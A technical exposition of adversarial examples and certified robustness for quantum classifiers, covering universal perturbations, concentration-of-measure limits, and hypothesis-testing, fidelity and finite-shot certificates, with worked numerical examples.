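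Gong and Deng (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Examples and Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, looked for single images that fool several classifiers at once. They used amplitude encoding, which rescales the pixel values to unit length and stores them as the entries of one state, so 256 pixels fit into eight qubits. They found altered digits that fooled all eight of their classifiers. The fidelity between the original and altered states was about 96%, which corresponds to a trace distance of at least 0.2, so the changes were not tiny. For states of a magnetic material, a perturbation strength of 0.18 made 37% of the test samples fool three classifiers at once.

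They also extended the theorem to k classifiers. If each of eight classifiers fails on 94% of the inputs, all eight fail together on at least half, because the remaining shares of 6% add up to at most half. In the example with a 1% error rate, this requirement increases the distance by only 23%. A second kind of attack, which applies one fixed perturbation to every input, reduced a classifier's accuracy on the magnetic states to about 50%, no better than guessing. The perturbation was more noticeable on digits, where the fidelity was only about 78%.

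Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the first demonstration on a quantum processor in *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits*. They trained a ten-qubit classifier to distinguish medical scans of hands and breasts, reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, and it reached 97% accuracy on test images. With full knowledge of the classifier, they then used an ordinary computer to calculate small changes to the 100 test images, and the processor misclassified all of the altered images. After adversarial training, accuracy approached 100% on both clean and attacked images, but the attacks were again of the same type as those used in training.

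Ren and colleagues also attacked a classifier of quantum data, which had to tell whether a chain of ten qubits had kept its initial pattern or lost it. After small rotations of each qubit, the classifier mislabeled all of the displayed states that had kept the pattern and half of those that had lost it. Together, these rotations may have moved the states a large trace distance, because at the largest angles the attack allowed, the fidelity with the original state would fall to about 0.07.

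These experiments show that quantum classifiers, like neural networks, have adversarial examples. Eight or ten qubits are too few to reveal an exponential trend, so the experiments do not show that the problem gets worse with size.

### Real data fill only a small part of the state space

Liao and colleagues object that the uniform assumption describes no practical task. They consider angle encoding, which uses one qubit per pixel and turns a pixel value u between 0 and 1 into the state cos(πu/2)|0⟩ + sin(πu/2)|1⟩. A uniformly random state has probability zero of encoding an image this way. A classifier could put all the states that don't encode images into a separate class, which would have probability 1, and the theorem would then imply nothing about the images. Gong and Deng also concede that real samples may occupy only a tiny part of the space.

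Liao and colleagues therefore replace the uniform distribution with a model of real data. A smooth function, such as a trained image generator, turns a list of normally distributed random numbers into an image. Angle encoding turns that image into a quantum state. Concentration of measure still applies to the random numbers, so if no class has more than half of the probability, most lists are close to one that leads to a different class, within a distance that doesn't grow with the length of the list.

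What matters is how far this moves the encoded state. Suppose the pixel changes add up to c, spread evenly over n pixels. Each qubit then turns by an angle of πc/(2n), so the fidelity is

cos²ⁿ(πc/(2n)) ≈ 1 − π²c²/(4n),

and the trace distance is about πc/(2√n). For c = 1 and the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, this is 0.056. For uniformly random states of 784 qubits, the earlier formula gives less than 10⁻¹¹⁷.

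The decline is slower only if c stays fixed as images gain pixels. Like the uniform result, this result is an upper limit on robustness, so it removes the argument for exponential fragility but does not guarantee robustness within any radius. Liao and colleagues note that for some classical networks, the actual robustness is one or two orders of magnitude below the corresponding limit.

They do propose one way to obtain a guarantee. The user measures each qubit separately on many copies of the input, finds the image whose encoding best fits the results, and classifies that image instead. This defense limits what an attacker gains from states that encode no image, but its guarantee is weak. If the nearest image with a different prediction is at a trace distance of 0.25, the guaranteed distance for 100 qubits is only 0.00016.

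### Guarantees from the score, the circuit and the encoding

In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Quantum Classifiers*, Dowling, West and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker who can change an image only before it is encoded. They prove three theorems for classifiers with two classes. The score y is the probability of one class minus that of the other, and its sign determines the prediction.

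The first theorem certifies single inputs. A perturbation with trace distance T changes each class probability by at most T, so it changes y by at most 2T. The prediction is safe as long as T is below |y|/2. A score of 0.4, for example, guarantees that no perturbation with trace distance below 0.2 can change the prediction, even if the attacker can alter the state itself. The theorem also holds on noisy devices, although noise tends to push the score toward 0. It requires the image to enter only at the start of the circuit, so it does not cover the image classifier of Ren and colleagues, which took in pixel values throughout.

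How much this protects an image depends on the encoding. Dowling and colleagues use pixel values directly as angles, so changing each of N values by at most ε gives a trace distance of up to about ε√N. For 784 pixels, a score of 0.4 then certifies changes of up to 0.2/28, or about 0.007, per pixel. With amplitude encoding, the trace distance is at most the length of the perturbation divided by the length of the image, and both lengths grow with √N. If the root mean square brightness is ½, the same score certifies changes of up to 0.1 per pixel for images of any size.

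For uniformly random states, scores are typically around 1/√d, which leaves almost nothing to certify. Dowling and colleagues reply that training pushes scores away from 0 on the data that matter. They argue that if the average score in favor of the correct class is above ½, new inputs from the same source are very likely to withstand a perturbation of trace distance 1/8. But an average does not guarantee this for most inputs, so each input's certificate has to come from its own score. For example, if a third of the inputs score 1 and the rest score 0.25, the average is ½, and slightly lower scores for the rest would leave two thirds of the inputs short of that distance.

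The second theorem is about strong attacks on a few pixels. With amplitude encoding, a few pixels barely change the state of a large image, so the first theorem is usually enough. With angle encoding, one pixel can turn its qubit into an orthogonal state. For inputs that resemble uniformly random states in their averages and variances, the probability that such an attack changes the score by at least δ is at most

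C / ((d + 1)δ²).

The number C measures how strongly the attacked qubits influence the measured ones. It is 0 if the circuit is too shallow to connect them, and grows as the circuit scrambles information, spreading it from each qubit over all the others. Since typical scores of random states are about 1/√(d + 1), the probability of a changed prediction is at most roughly C. This bound is informative only if C is well below 1.

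This theorem does not certify any individual input. It applies only to typical random states, so it relies on the same assumption that Liao and colleagues reject. The calculation also averages over inputs while keeping the attack fixed, so it does not cover an attacker who chooses the worst change for each input.

The third theorem considers one perturbation that reverses the score of every possible input. An attacker who changes pixels under angle encoding can only rotate each qubit separately. Dowling and colleagues prove that the distance between the required operation and the nearest combination of separate rotations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

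1 − e^(−S/2),

where S measures how strongly the operation entangles the qubits. For S = 2 the distance is at least 0.63, and for S = 10 at least 0.993. In chaotic circuits S grows with depth, so the attacker cannot get close to that operation. Clifford circuits, which use a restricted set of gates and are easy to simulate classically, give no such protection. For them, separate rotations can always reverse every score.

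The proof covers only exact reversal of every score. Dowling and colleagues conjecture that chaotic circuits also resist perturbations that merely flip every prediction. In their simulations, optimized attacks on deep random circuits with more than six qubits flipped only about half of the predictions, no more than a strong random perturbation did. But flipping half of the predictions already reduces an accurate two-class classifier to chance accuracy, as Gong and Deng's universal perturbation did. Deep, chaotic circuits can also be very hard to train. A few layers were enough to tell handwritten 0s from 1s with high accuracy, but attacks became noticeably weaker only in much deeper circuits.

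### Where the question stands

*Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (2023) presents both the exponential result for random states and the 1/√n result for structured data, and calls for testing attacks on common datasets and real quantum hardware. In *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), gradient attacks on the classical input fooled a quantum classifier, while uniform noise on the encoding angles had almost no effect. The paper suggests that the space of quantum states may be less vulnerable than the space of classical inputs. But the attacks were chosen to fool the classifier while the noise was random, and random noise is also much less harmful than chosen perturbations to classical networks.

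A 2026 survey by Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, also titled *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, still describes quantum models as vulnerable. It reports that attacks and defenses carried over from classical machine learning work to varying degrees, often depending on the circuit and the encoding. The theorems above prove neither exponential fragility nor general robustness for realistic data. Having many qubits does not by itself rule out a useful certified radius, but the radius has to be calculated for each input.

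## The robustness condition from quantum hypothesis testing

A certificate for a quantum classifier has to bound how far a perturbation of the input state can shift the class probabilities. The trace distance between the clean and perturbed states gives a simple bound. Weber and colleagues improved on it in 2020 by treating the classifier as a hypothesis test between the two states, much as Cohen and colleagues had done for noisy images in 2019. From here on, σ is the clean state, not the strength of added noise, and ρ is the perturbed state.

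### The Hölder bound

Let T be the trace distance between σ and ρ. No outcome probability can differ by more than T between the two states. Class A therefore keeps a probability of at least p_A − T, and no other class can rise above p_B + T. Class A stays ahead if

T < (p_A − p_B)/2.

Weber and colleagues call this the Hölder duality bound, after the inequality they use to derive the limit on outcome probabilities. Guan, Fang and Ying (2020) found it independently in *Robustness Verification of Quantum Machine Learning*. In their version, if p_A − p_B is above 2√ε, no state with an infidelity of at most ε can change the prediction. This version follows from the condition on T because T never exceeds the square root of the infidelity. The first theorem of Dowling and colleagues is the same bound for two classes. The bound's counterpart in smoothing is the total variation bound.

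The Hölder bound is simple but loose. Suppose that the clean state is |0⟩, the perturbed state is the one at θ = 50°, and a two-class classifier returns A with probability 0.9 for |0⟩. The trace distance between the states is sin 25°, or 0.42. The bound then guarantees only that the probability of A for the perturbed state is at least 0.48, which is below 1/2, so it gives no certificate.

But a classifier with p_A = 0.9 cannot lose that much. Only one measurement gives the full difference of 0.42 between these two states, and a classifier that used it would have p_A = 0.71 for the clean state and 0.29 for the perturbed one. Any measurement that gives A a probability of 0.9 for the clean state gives it at least 0.53 for the perturbed state, so the prediction does not change. The Hölder bound is more pessimistic because it subtracts the full 0.42 from 0.9.

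With p_A = 0.9, the Hölder bound certifies states up to θ = 47°, but the prediction is safe up to 53°. The bound always certifies less than the full safe range when p_A + p_B = 1 and both states are pure. For some pairs of mixed states, it is exact. Uniform noise against l1 attacks is a classical example, because the tight radius comes directly from the total variation distance.

### The best quantum test

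To find the worst classifier with a given p_A, we first need the best test. A test between σ and ρ is a measurement with two outcomes, "accept σ" and "reject σ". A matrix M whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1 represents the second outcome. The two error probabilities are

α(M) = Tr(Mσ) (type I: rejecting σ when the state is σ),

β(M) = 1 − Tr(Mρ) (type II: accepting σ when the state is ρ).

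Let β\*(a) be the smallest type II error that any test can achieve with a type I error of at most a. Finding it is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices with no negative eigenvalues:

minimize β(M), subject to α(M) ≤ a and all eigenvalues of M between 0 and 1.

Standard solvers handle such problems in time polynomial in the size of the matrix, but the matrix for n qubits has 2ⁿ rows, or 1,024 for ten qubits.

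The optimal tests also have an explicit form. Li (2012), in *Second-order asymptotics for quantum hypothesis testing*, traces it to work by Helstrom and Holevo in the 1970s. Choose a number t ≥ 0 and compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of ρ − tσ. The test rejects σ on the eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, accepts it on those with negative eigenvalues, and may choose at random where the eigenvalue is zero:

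M_t = P₊ + q·P₀.

Here P₊ and P₀ are the projections onto the eigenvectors with positive and zero eigenvalues, and q is a number between 0 and 1. Weber and colleagues call such matrices Helstrom operators.

The proof that they are optimal takes only a few lines. For any test M, the quantity Tr(M(ρ − tσ)) is a sum of the eigenvalues of ρ − tσ, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The sum is largest if every positive eigenvalue has weight 1 and every negative one has weight 0, which is what M_t does. Therefore

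Tr(Mρ) − t·Tr(Mσ) ≤ Tr(M_tρ) − t·Tr(M_tσ).

Writing this in terms of the two errors gives

β(M) − β(M_t) ≥ t·(α(M_t) − α(M)).

If M's type I error is no larger than M_t's, the right side is at least 0, so M's type II error is at least as large as M_t's. Raising t makes the test reject less often, and Weber and colleagues prove that for any desired type I error, some choice of t and q achieves it.

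When σ and ρ are both diagonal, this is the classical Neyman-Pearson lemma. In the earlier example, the three possible noisy images have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% for the clean input and 20%, 40% and 40% for the perturbed one. With these probabilities on the diagonals of σ and ρ, and t = 1, the eigenvalues of ρ − tσ are −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The test rejects the third image and accepts the first. If it also rejects the second half of the time, its type I error is 10% + 20% = 30% and its type II error is 20% + 20% = 40%.

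Quantum states generally do not share eigenvectors, which Li names as a main reason why quantum hypothesis testing is harder. One qubit is enough to see the difference. Let σ be |0⟩, let ρ be the state at θ = 60°, and allow a type I error of 0.1. The right threshold is t = 1.65, for which ρ − tσ has the rows (−0.90, 0.43) and (0.43, 0.25). Its only positive eigenvalue is 0.39, and the eigenvector is (0.32, 0.95). The best test therefore rejects σ if it finds the qubit in the state

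0.32|0⟩ + 0.95|1⟩.

This happens with probability 0.10 for the clean state and 0.56 for the perturbed state. The type II error is therefore 0.44, as Weber and colleagues report for this example.

In the diagonal case, t only decides which of the three images lead to rejection. Here the eigenvector rotates as t changes, so changing the type I error requires changing the measurement. If both states are pure, the calculation does not get harder with more qubits, because they span only a two-dimensional space.

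### Theorem 1: no classifier beats the best test

A quantum classifier applies a circuit and then a measurement, which we can combine into a single measurement of the input state. Let the matrix Λ_k represent the outcome "class k" of this combined measurement. The probability of class k is then Tr(Λ_kσ) for the clean state σ and Tr(Λ_kρ) for the perturbed state ρ. Each Λ_k has eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and the matrices Λ_k sum to the identity matrix I.

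Suppose that class A has a probability of at least p_A for the clean state and every other class has at most p_B, with p_A above p_B. Theorem 1 of Weber and colleagues guarantees that the classifier also returns A for ρ if

β\*(1 − p_A) + β\*(p_B) > 1.

The proof uses the classifier as a test in two ways:

1. Let the test accept σ if the outcome is A and reject it otherwise, so that M = I − Λ_A. Its type I error is at most 1 − p_A. Its type II error is the probability of A for the perturbed state. No test with this type I error can have a type II error below β\*(1 − p_A), so A has at least this probability for ρ.
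2. For any other class k, let the test reject σ if the outcome is k, so that M = Λ_k. Its type I error is at most p_B. Its type II error is the probability that the outcome for ρ is not k, which is at least β\*(p_B). Class k therefore has a probability of at most 1 − β\*(p_B) for ρ.
3. Class A stays ahead if its lower bound is above the upper bound for every other class, which means β\*(1 − p_A) > 1 − β\*(p_B). Moving one term to the other side gives the condition.

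If nothing is known about the other classes except that they share the remaining probability, then p_B = 1 − p_A. The two terms are now equal, and the condition becomes

β\*(1 − p_A) > ½.

For p_A = 0.9, the state at θ = 50° passes with a value of 0.53, and the state at θ = 60° fails with a value of 0.44.

The theorem certifies every state that the Hölder bound does. The two errors of any test add up to at least 1 − T, so β\*(1 − p_A) is at least p_A − T and β\*(p_B) is at least 1 − p_B − T. Their sum is at least 1 + p_A − p_B − 2T, which is above 1 whenever T is below (p_A − p_B)/2.

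The proof does not depend on how ρ arose, so the condition covers errors from a faulty device as well as attacks. But it requires the classifier to apply the same Λ_k to both states. Constant noise inside the circuit is allowed because it is part of Λ_k, but the theorem does not cover a circuit whose behavior drifts between the clean and the perturbed input. The input must also enter only at the start of the circuit, as in the theorem of Dowling and colleagues.

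The certificate still holds when a classifier uses many shots, because the classifier measures each copy of the state separately and in the same way. In every shot the perturbed state gives A with a probability of at least 0.53, so more shots only make a majority for A more certain, although it may take a few thousand to see one this narrow. However, as Li notes, any two different states can be distinguished with arbitrarily small error given enough copies. For |0⟩ and the state at θ = 50°, the fidelity is 0.82 for one copy but only 0.14 for ten copies taken together. A classifier that measures ten copies jointly is a different classifier whose input is the ten-copy state, so its certificate has to use the lower fidelity.

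### Theorem 2: the worst-case classifier

Theorem 2 of Weber and colleagues shows that the condition is tight if p_A + p_B = 1. Suppose that ρ violates it, so that β\*(1 − p_A) is at most ½. Let M be the best test with a type I error of exactly 1 − p_A, and turn it into a classifier:

Λ_A = I − M, Λ_B = M, and Λ_k = 0 for all other classes.

For the clean state, this classifier gives A probability p_A and B probability 1 − p_A = p_B, as required. For the perturbed state, it gives A probability β\*(1 − p_A). If this is below ½, the classifier predicts B, and if it is exactly ½, there is a tie. Someone who knows only p_A and p_B cannot rule out this classifier, so no valid certificate based on those values alone can include ρ.

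For the state at θ = 60° and p_A = 0.9, the worst-case classifier returns A if it finds the qubit in the state 0.95|0⟩ − 0.32|1⟩, which happens with probability 0.90 for |0⟩ and 0.44 for the perturbed state. A classifier with a plus sign in place of the minus sign returns A with probabilities 0.90 and 0.96. So a particular classifier may keep its prediction even when the condition fails. Weber and colleagues present an example classifier that supposedly changes its prediction for this state, but with the angles they give, it returns A with probability 0.83.

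The requirement p_A + p_B = 1 is met in every two-class problem. It is also met with more classes if p_A is above ½ and the user sets p_B to 1 − p_A, without using any further knowledge of the runner-up. Weber and colleagues left open whether the condition is tight when p_A + p_B is less than 1. The revised version of *Robustness Verification of Quantum Classifiers* (Guan, Fang and Ying, 2020) shows that it is not, because its bound certifies additional states.

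Even where the condition is tight, the radius it certifies can be smaller than the true radius of a known classifier. A classifier that ignores its input and returns A in 90% of shots has an infinite radius, but its certificate, computed from p_A = 0.9, ends at θ = 53°. The review by Guan and Ying (2026), *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning*, separates bounds that need only the outcome probabilities from exact radii that need a full description of the circuit. The exact radii also come from a semidefinite program, which fixes the classifier and searches for the nearest state with a different prediction, whereas the program of Weber and colleagues fixes the two states and searches for the worst measurement.

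### Beside the proof for randomized smoothing

The two proofs follow the same steps. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the hypotheses are probability distributions instead of quantum states.

| Step | Randomized smoothing | Quantum classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | Noisy copies of the clean input | Clean state σ |
| Alternative | Noisy copies of the perturbed input | Perturbed state ρ |
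| Best test rejects | Where the ratio of perturbed to clean density is above t | On eigenvectors of ρ − tσ with positive eigenvalues |
| Least probability of A after the perturbation | Probability of the half-space S_A | β\*(1 − p_A) |
| Greatest probability of another class | Probability of the half-space S_B | 1 − β\*(p_B) |
| Proved tight for | p_A + p_B ≤ 1 | p_A + p_B = 1 |

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) writes the Neyman-Pearson lemma as a search over functions for the worst classifier. β\*(1 − p_A) comes from the same search over matrices.

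The quantum condition even reproduces the classical radius. For normal noise and a perturbation whose length is s standard deviations of that noise, the smallest type II errors are

β\*(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s) and β\*(p_B) = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s).

Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when s is less than ½·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which is the radius of Cohen and colleagues divided by the noise's standard deviation.

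The difference in the last row of the table comes from combining two worst cases. In smoothing, the worst half-spaces for A and B do not overlap, so a single classifier can contain both. The corresponding quantum tests usually have different eigenvectors, so a single measurement generally cannot contain both. When p_A + p_B = 1, it can, because the two tests are the same.

The proofs also give different results when a classifier is certain. As p_A approaches 1, the smoothing radius grows without limit. Normal noise can reach every point, so a base classifier that always returns A under noise must return A practically everywhere. A quantum classifier, however, can return A with certainty for |0⟩ and never for |1⟩, so a p_A of 1 guarantees the prediction only up to θ = 90°, halfway between those states.

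### Whether a quantum classifier needs added noise

Weber and colleagues claim that the quantum case has an advantage. They argue that a classical classifier can have an optimal robustness bound only with added noise, and that it must then also be trained with that noise. Their own condition needs no added noise, although they say adding some can strengthen it.

The claim is correct for certificates from hypothesis testing. Without noise, a test that checks which of two images is present makes no errors, so β\* is 0 and the condition fails for every perturbation. Non-orthogonal quantum states overlap without any added noise, so even the best test makes errors.

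However, the claim does not hold for all certificates. The Lipschitz certificate needs no noise and is tight given the margin and the Lipschitz constant, and a linear classifier has an exact radius. Quantum classifiers resemble these cases because, for any circuit, each class probability is linear in the density operator and cannot change by more than the trace distance between the input states. A classical network needs special layers or added noise to have a comparable limit.

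The computational advantage is also smaller than it sounds. A classical network without noise gives its scores in a single run, whereas a quantum classifier gives one random outcome per shot. A user therefore has to estimate p_A from many shots, much as smoothing estimates it from many noisy copies.

For classical data, moreover, the overlap depends on how the user encodes the data. Take a single pixel with a brightness u between 0 and 1, and suppose that p_A = 0.9:

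- One option is to write the brightness as eight bits and store each bit as |0⟩ or |1⟩. Any two brightness levels then give orthogonal states, and the condition certifies no change at all, just as for a classical image without noise.
- With angle encoding from |0⟩ for black to |1⟩ for white, changing u by Δ turns the state by 180° × Δ in θ, so the limit of 53° certifies changes of up to 0.30 in this pixel if the others stay the same.
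- If four qubits each hold the same angle-encoded pixel and the circuit can measure them jointly, the states overlap less, and the certified change falls to 0.15.

The encoding therefore helps determine how much nearby images overlap, as the noise level does in smoothing. A user who encodes images chooses this overlap even without adding any randomness. The overlap comes from the data themselves only when they are quantum states to begin with.

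## Turning the condition into a radius: fidelity, trace distance and more than two classes

The condition from hypothesis testing applies to one perturbed state at a time, and checking it requires solving an optimization problem. A certified radius has to cover all states within some distance. For pure states, this is easy because the smallest type II error depends only on p_A and the fidelity F between the clean and perturbed states. The condition then becomes a lower bound on F, and the prediction is guaranteed not to change when the fidelity is above that bound.

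### The fidelity floor for pure states

Two pure states span a plane, so we can draw them as arrows of length 1 with an angle φ between them, where cos²φ = F. (For one qubit, φ is half of θ.) The best test accepts the clean state if it finds the system in a certain state |a⟩ of this plane. To accept the clean state with probability p_A, |a⟩ must lie at an angle ω from it, where cos²ω = p_A. The test accepts the perturbed state least often if |a⟩ lies on the far side of the clean state, at an angle ω + φ from the perturbed one. Therefore

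β\*(1 − p_A) = cos²(ω + φ),

as long as the two angles add up to at most 90°.

With two classes, this value has to exceed ½, so ω + φ must stay below 45°. In terms of the fidelity, this means

F > cos²(45° − ω) = ½ + √(p_A(1 − p_A)).

Weber and colleagues derived the same floor from the eigenvalues of ρ − tσ. It is equivalent to their condition for pure states, so it is tight whenever p_A + p_B = 1.

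For p_A = 0.9, the fidelity floor is 0.5 + √0.09 = 0.8. Since T² = 1 − F for pure states, the prediction is safe up to a trace distance of √0.2, or 0.447, compared with 0.4 from the Hölder bound. The one-qubit state at θ = 60°, which failed the testing condition, has a fidelity of 0.75, so it is also below the floor. Calculating its type II error from the angles again gives cos²(18.4° + 30°) = 0.44.

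| p_A | Fidelity floor | Trace distance, pure states | Trace distance, Hölder bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.990 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 0.933 | 0.259 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.800 | 0.447 | 0.400 |
| 0.99 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.490 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 |

The two trace distances are almost equal when p_A is close to 1/2 and differ by a factor of √2 when p_A = 1. For a single qubit, the minimum fidelity limits the angle θ to arcsin(2p_A − 1), which is the earlier 53° for p_A = 0.9.

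### Mixed states

An attacker can mix states by choosing among them at random, and noise in a device usually turns a pure state into a mixed one. Weber and colleagues use Uhlmann's theorem to extend the floor to mixed states. We can treat any mixed state as one part of a larger system in a pure state, called a purification. By the theorem, any two mixed states ρ and σ have purifications whose fidelity equals F(ρ, σ). A classifier that measures only the original part gives the same class probabilities for a purification as for the mixed state. The floor for pure states therefore applies to the purifications with the same p_A, and so to ρ and σ.

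A lower floor would already fail for pure states, so the bound is tight as a statement about fidelity alone. For a particular mixed state it can still be very loose. Phase damping, a common kind of noise, multiplies the off-diagonal entries of a qubit's density operator by √(1 − γ), where γ is the noise strength. If the clean state is the one at θ = 90°, its fidelity with the damped state is

f = ½(1 + √(1 − γ)).

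For p_A = 0.9, f stays above the floor of 0.8 up to γ = 0.64. The damped state is a mixture of the clean state, with probability f, and the orthogonal state. A classifier that returns A with probability 0.9 for the clean state therefore returns it with probability at least 0.9f for the mixture, and 0.9f stays above ½ up to γ = 0.988. In this example, the testing condition of Weber and colleagues, applied directly to the damped state, certifies robustness to much stronger noise than the limit they derive from the fidelity, although they call their limits for this kind of noise tight.

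The trace-distance radius of 0.447 does not carry over to mixed states at all. The states of one qubit correspond to the points of a ball with radius 1, where pure states lie on the surface and mixed states inside. The trace distance is half the ordinary distance between two points. Suppose |0⟩ is at the top, and a classifier that measures the qubit along a tilted axis returns A for it with probability 0.9. The states on which this classifier ties form a flat disk through the center of the ball:

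- The nearest pure state on the disk lies on its edge, at a distance of 0.894 from the top. This is a trace distance of 0.447, the limit for pure states.
- The nearest point of the whole disk lies inside the ball, at a distance of 0.8. This is a trace distance of 0.4, exactly the Hölder bound.

The classifier assigns mixed states just beyond that inner point to class B. Their fidelity with |0⟩ is about 0.68, well below the floor, so the fidelity certificate does not cover them. The same construction works for every p_A above ½, so if an attacker can use mixed states, no trace-distance radius based on p_A alone can exceed the Hölder bound. Weber and colleagues also derived a trace-distance radius for mixed perturbed states from the pure-state result. It is less than 0.1 here, and they note that it is always below the Hölder bound.

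Guan and colleagues recommend fidelity over trace distance for a different reason. Trace distance measures how well two states can be told apart from a single copy, but a classifier uses many copies. For nearly identical states, the infidelity determines, to within a factor of about two, how many copies are needed to tell them apart reliably, while the trace distance leaves that number uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. This argument is not conclusive, because a classifier that measures its copies one at a time depends only on the outcome probabilities for a single copy, and the trace distance directly limits how much those can differ between the two states.

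A more practical advantage is that laboratories usually report the quality of their states as a fidelity. Guan and colleagues cite 99.99% for preparing a single qubit. By the formula above, a two-class prediction withstands an infidelity of 0.0001 if p_A is just above 0.51.

### More than two classes

If p_B is smaller than 1 − p_A, the full condition β\*(1 − p_A) + β\*(p_B) > 1 also has a closed form. Let ω′ be the angle with sin²ω′ = p_B. The second term is then cos²(ω′ + φ), and the condition becomes ω + ω′ + 2φ < 90°. The certified infidelity is

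½ · (1 − √(p_A·p_B) − √((1 − p_A)(1 − p_B))).

Guan and colleagues give a simpler and larger bound:

½ · (√p_A − √p_B)².

If p_A + p_B = 1, the two formulas agree, because both reduce to ½ − √(p_A·p_B). If the sum is less than 1, the second formula always gives a larger value. The table lists the Hölder bound as an infidelity, (p_A − p_B)²/4.

| p_A | p_B | Hölder | Hypothesis testing | Guan and colleagues |
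|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.050 |

The last two columns differ by up to a factor of about two when both probabilities are small, as can happen with many classes. In the last two rows, setting p_B to 1 − p_A would give no certificate, because p_A is not above ½.

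The proof by Guan and colleagues uses the outcome probabilities instead of the states. Let p_k and q_k be the probabilities of class k for the clean and perturbed states.

1. No circuit or measurement can make two states easier to tell apart, so the outcome probabilities overlap at least as much as the states do: Σ√(p_k·q_k) ≥ √F.
2. Suppose the perturbed state leads to a tie, q_A = q_B. The sum in step 1 is then √q_A·(√p_A + √p_B) plus the terms for the other classes. Since all the q_k add up to 1, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the square of the sum is at most ½(√p_A + √p_B)² + 1 − p_A − p_B.
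3. This expression equals 1 − ½(√p_A − √p_B)². A tie therefore requires an infidelity of at least ½(√p_A − √p_B)².
4. If B is ahead of A, shifting the q_k gradually toward the p_k passes through a tie and never lowers the sum. So a change of prediction requires at least as much infidelity as a tie. Any other class starts with at most p_B and needs at least as much as B.

The bound is tight because the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality can become an equality, as the following example shows. Let p_A = 0.5 and p_B = 0.2, with two further classes at 0.15 each. Two qubits have four joint outcomes, one for each class, so the clean state can have amplitudes √0.5, √0.2, √0.15 and √0.15. The perturbed state replaces the first two amplitudes with their average, (√0.5 + √0.2)/2, keeps the last two, and is then rescaled to length 1. Its class probabilities are 34.5%, 34.5%, 15.5% and 15.5%, so classes A and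 B are tied. The infidelity between the two states is 0.034, which equals the bound. A slightly larger change in the same direction makes B win.

The testing condition certifies infidelities only up to 0.026 because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. At an infidelity of 0.034, one measurement could lower the probability of A to 0.319 and another could raise the probability of B to 0.365, but no single measurement with the stated p_A and p_B can do enough of both to put B ahead. The testing condition is therefore not tight when p_A + p_B is below 1.

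### A finite number of shots

All these formulas need p_A, but an experiment provides only counts. Weber and colleagues run the circuit N times and take the most frequent class. From its share of the shots they subtract a safety margin given by Hoeffding's inequality,

√(ln(1/α) / (2N)),

where α is the accepted failure probability. If the result is above ½, it serves as p_A in the two-class formula. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

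Suppose that 900 of 1,000 shots return A and α = 0.001. The margin is 0.059, so the lower bound for p_A is 0.841, and the certified infidelity is 0.5 − √(0.841 × 0.159), or about 0.13. If p_A were known to be 0.9, it would be 0.20. If the observed share of A stays at 90%, the certified infidelity is 0.05 with 100 shots, 0.18 with 10,000 and 0.19 with 100,000.

Hoeffding's inequality is simple but loose, especially when nearly all shots agree. The Clopper-Pearson bound used in randomized smoothing gives a lower bound of about 0.867 for the same 900 shots, which raises the certified infidelity to 0.16. If all 1,000 shots return A, the certified infidelity is 0.26 with Hoeffding's inequality and 0.42 with Clopper-Pearson.

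With more than two classes, the tighter formula also needs an upper bound for every other class. Suppose an earlier batch of shots has selected A from ten classes as the candidate, and 1,000 new shots give A 50% and the runner-up 20%. One way to keep the total failure probability at 0.001 is to allow 0.0001 for each of the ten bounds. The margin is then 0.068, so p_A is at least 0.432 and p_B at most 0.268. The certified infidelity is 0.010, less than a third of the 0.034 that could be certified if 50% and 20% were the exact probabilities, but the two-class procedure would have abstained.

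Guan and Ying suggest computing the bound directly from the observed frequencies. Without a safety margin, the result is an estimate, not a certificate. When p_A is 0.9, for example, the estimate exceeds the true bound in roughly half of experiments.

Fidelity is symmetric, so measurements on an imperfectly prepared state can also certify the classification of the intended state. Suppose an operator knows only that the state a device prepared has a fidelity of at least 0.95 with the intended one. If 900 of 1,000 shots on the prepared state return A, the certified infidelity is 0.13, which is more than the possible error of 0.05. The operator can therefore conclude that the intended state would also be classified as A, without ever having prepared it.

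### From fidelity to a change in the input

For quantum data, a bound on the infidelity may be all that a user needs. Classical data, such as an image or a table of measurements, also requires a bound on how far the encoded state can move when the input changes by a given amount. Saxena, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certifiably Robust Encoding Schemes* that without this second bound, a certificate for states guarantees nothing about classical inputs.

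This is straightforward for angle encoding. Let each feature x (such as a pixel value) put its own qubit in the state cos(x/2)|0⟩ + sin(x/2)|1⟩, so that x is the angle θ in radians. If the features change by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the fidelity is the product of the separate fidelities:

F = cos²(δ₁/2) · cos²(δ₂/2) · …

For a floor of 0.8, a change in a single feature is safe up to 0.927 radians (53.1°). A change spread thinly over many features is safe up to an l2 length of √(−4 ln 0.8), or 0.945. The certified l2 radius must cover both cases, so it is 0.927 for any number of features.

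The radius also depends on the units of x. Dowling and colleagues use x instead of x/2 in the formula for the state, which halves the radius to 0.464. With x/2, if pixel brightness from 0 to 1 corresponds to angles from 0 to π, the l2 radius in units of brightness is 0.927/π, or 0.295. For an image with 784 pixels, this allows every pixel to change by about 0.011.

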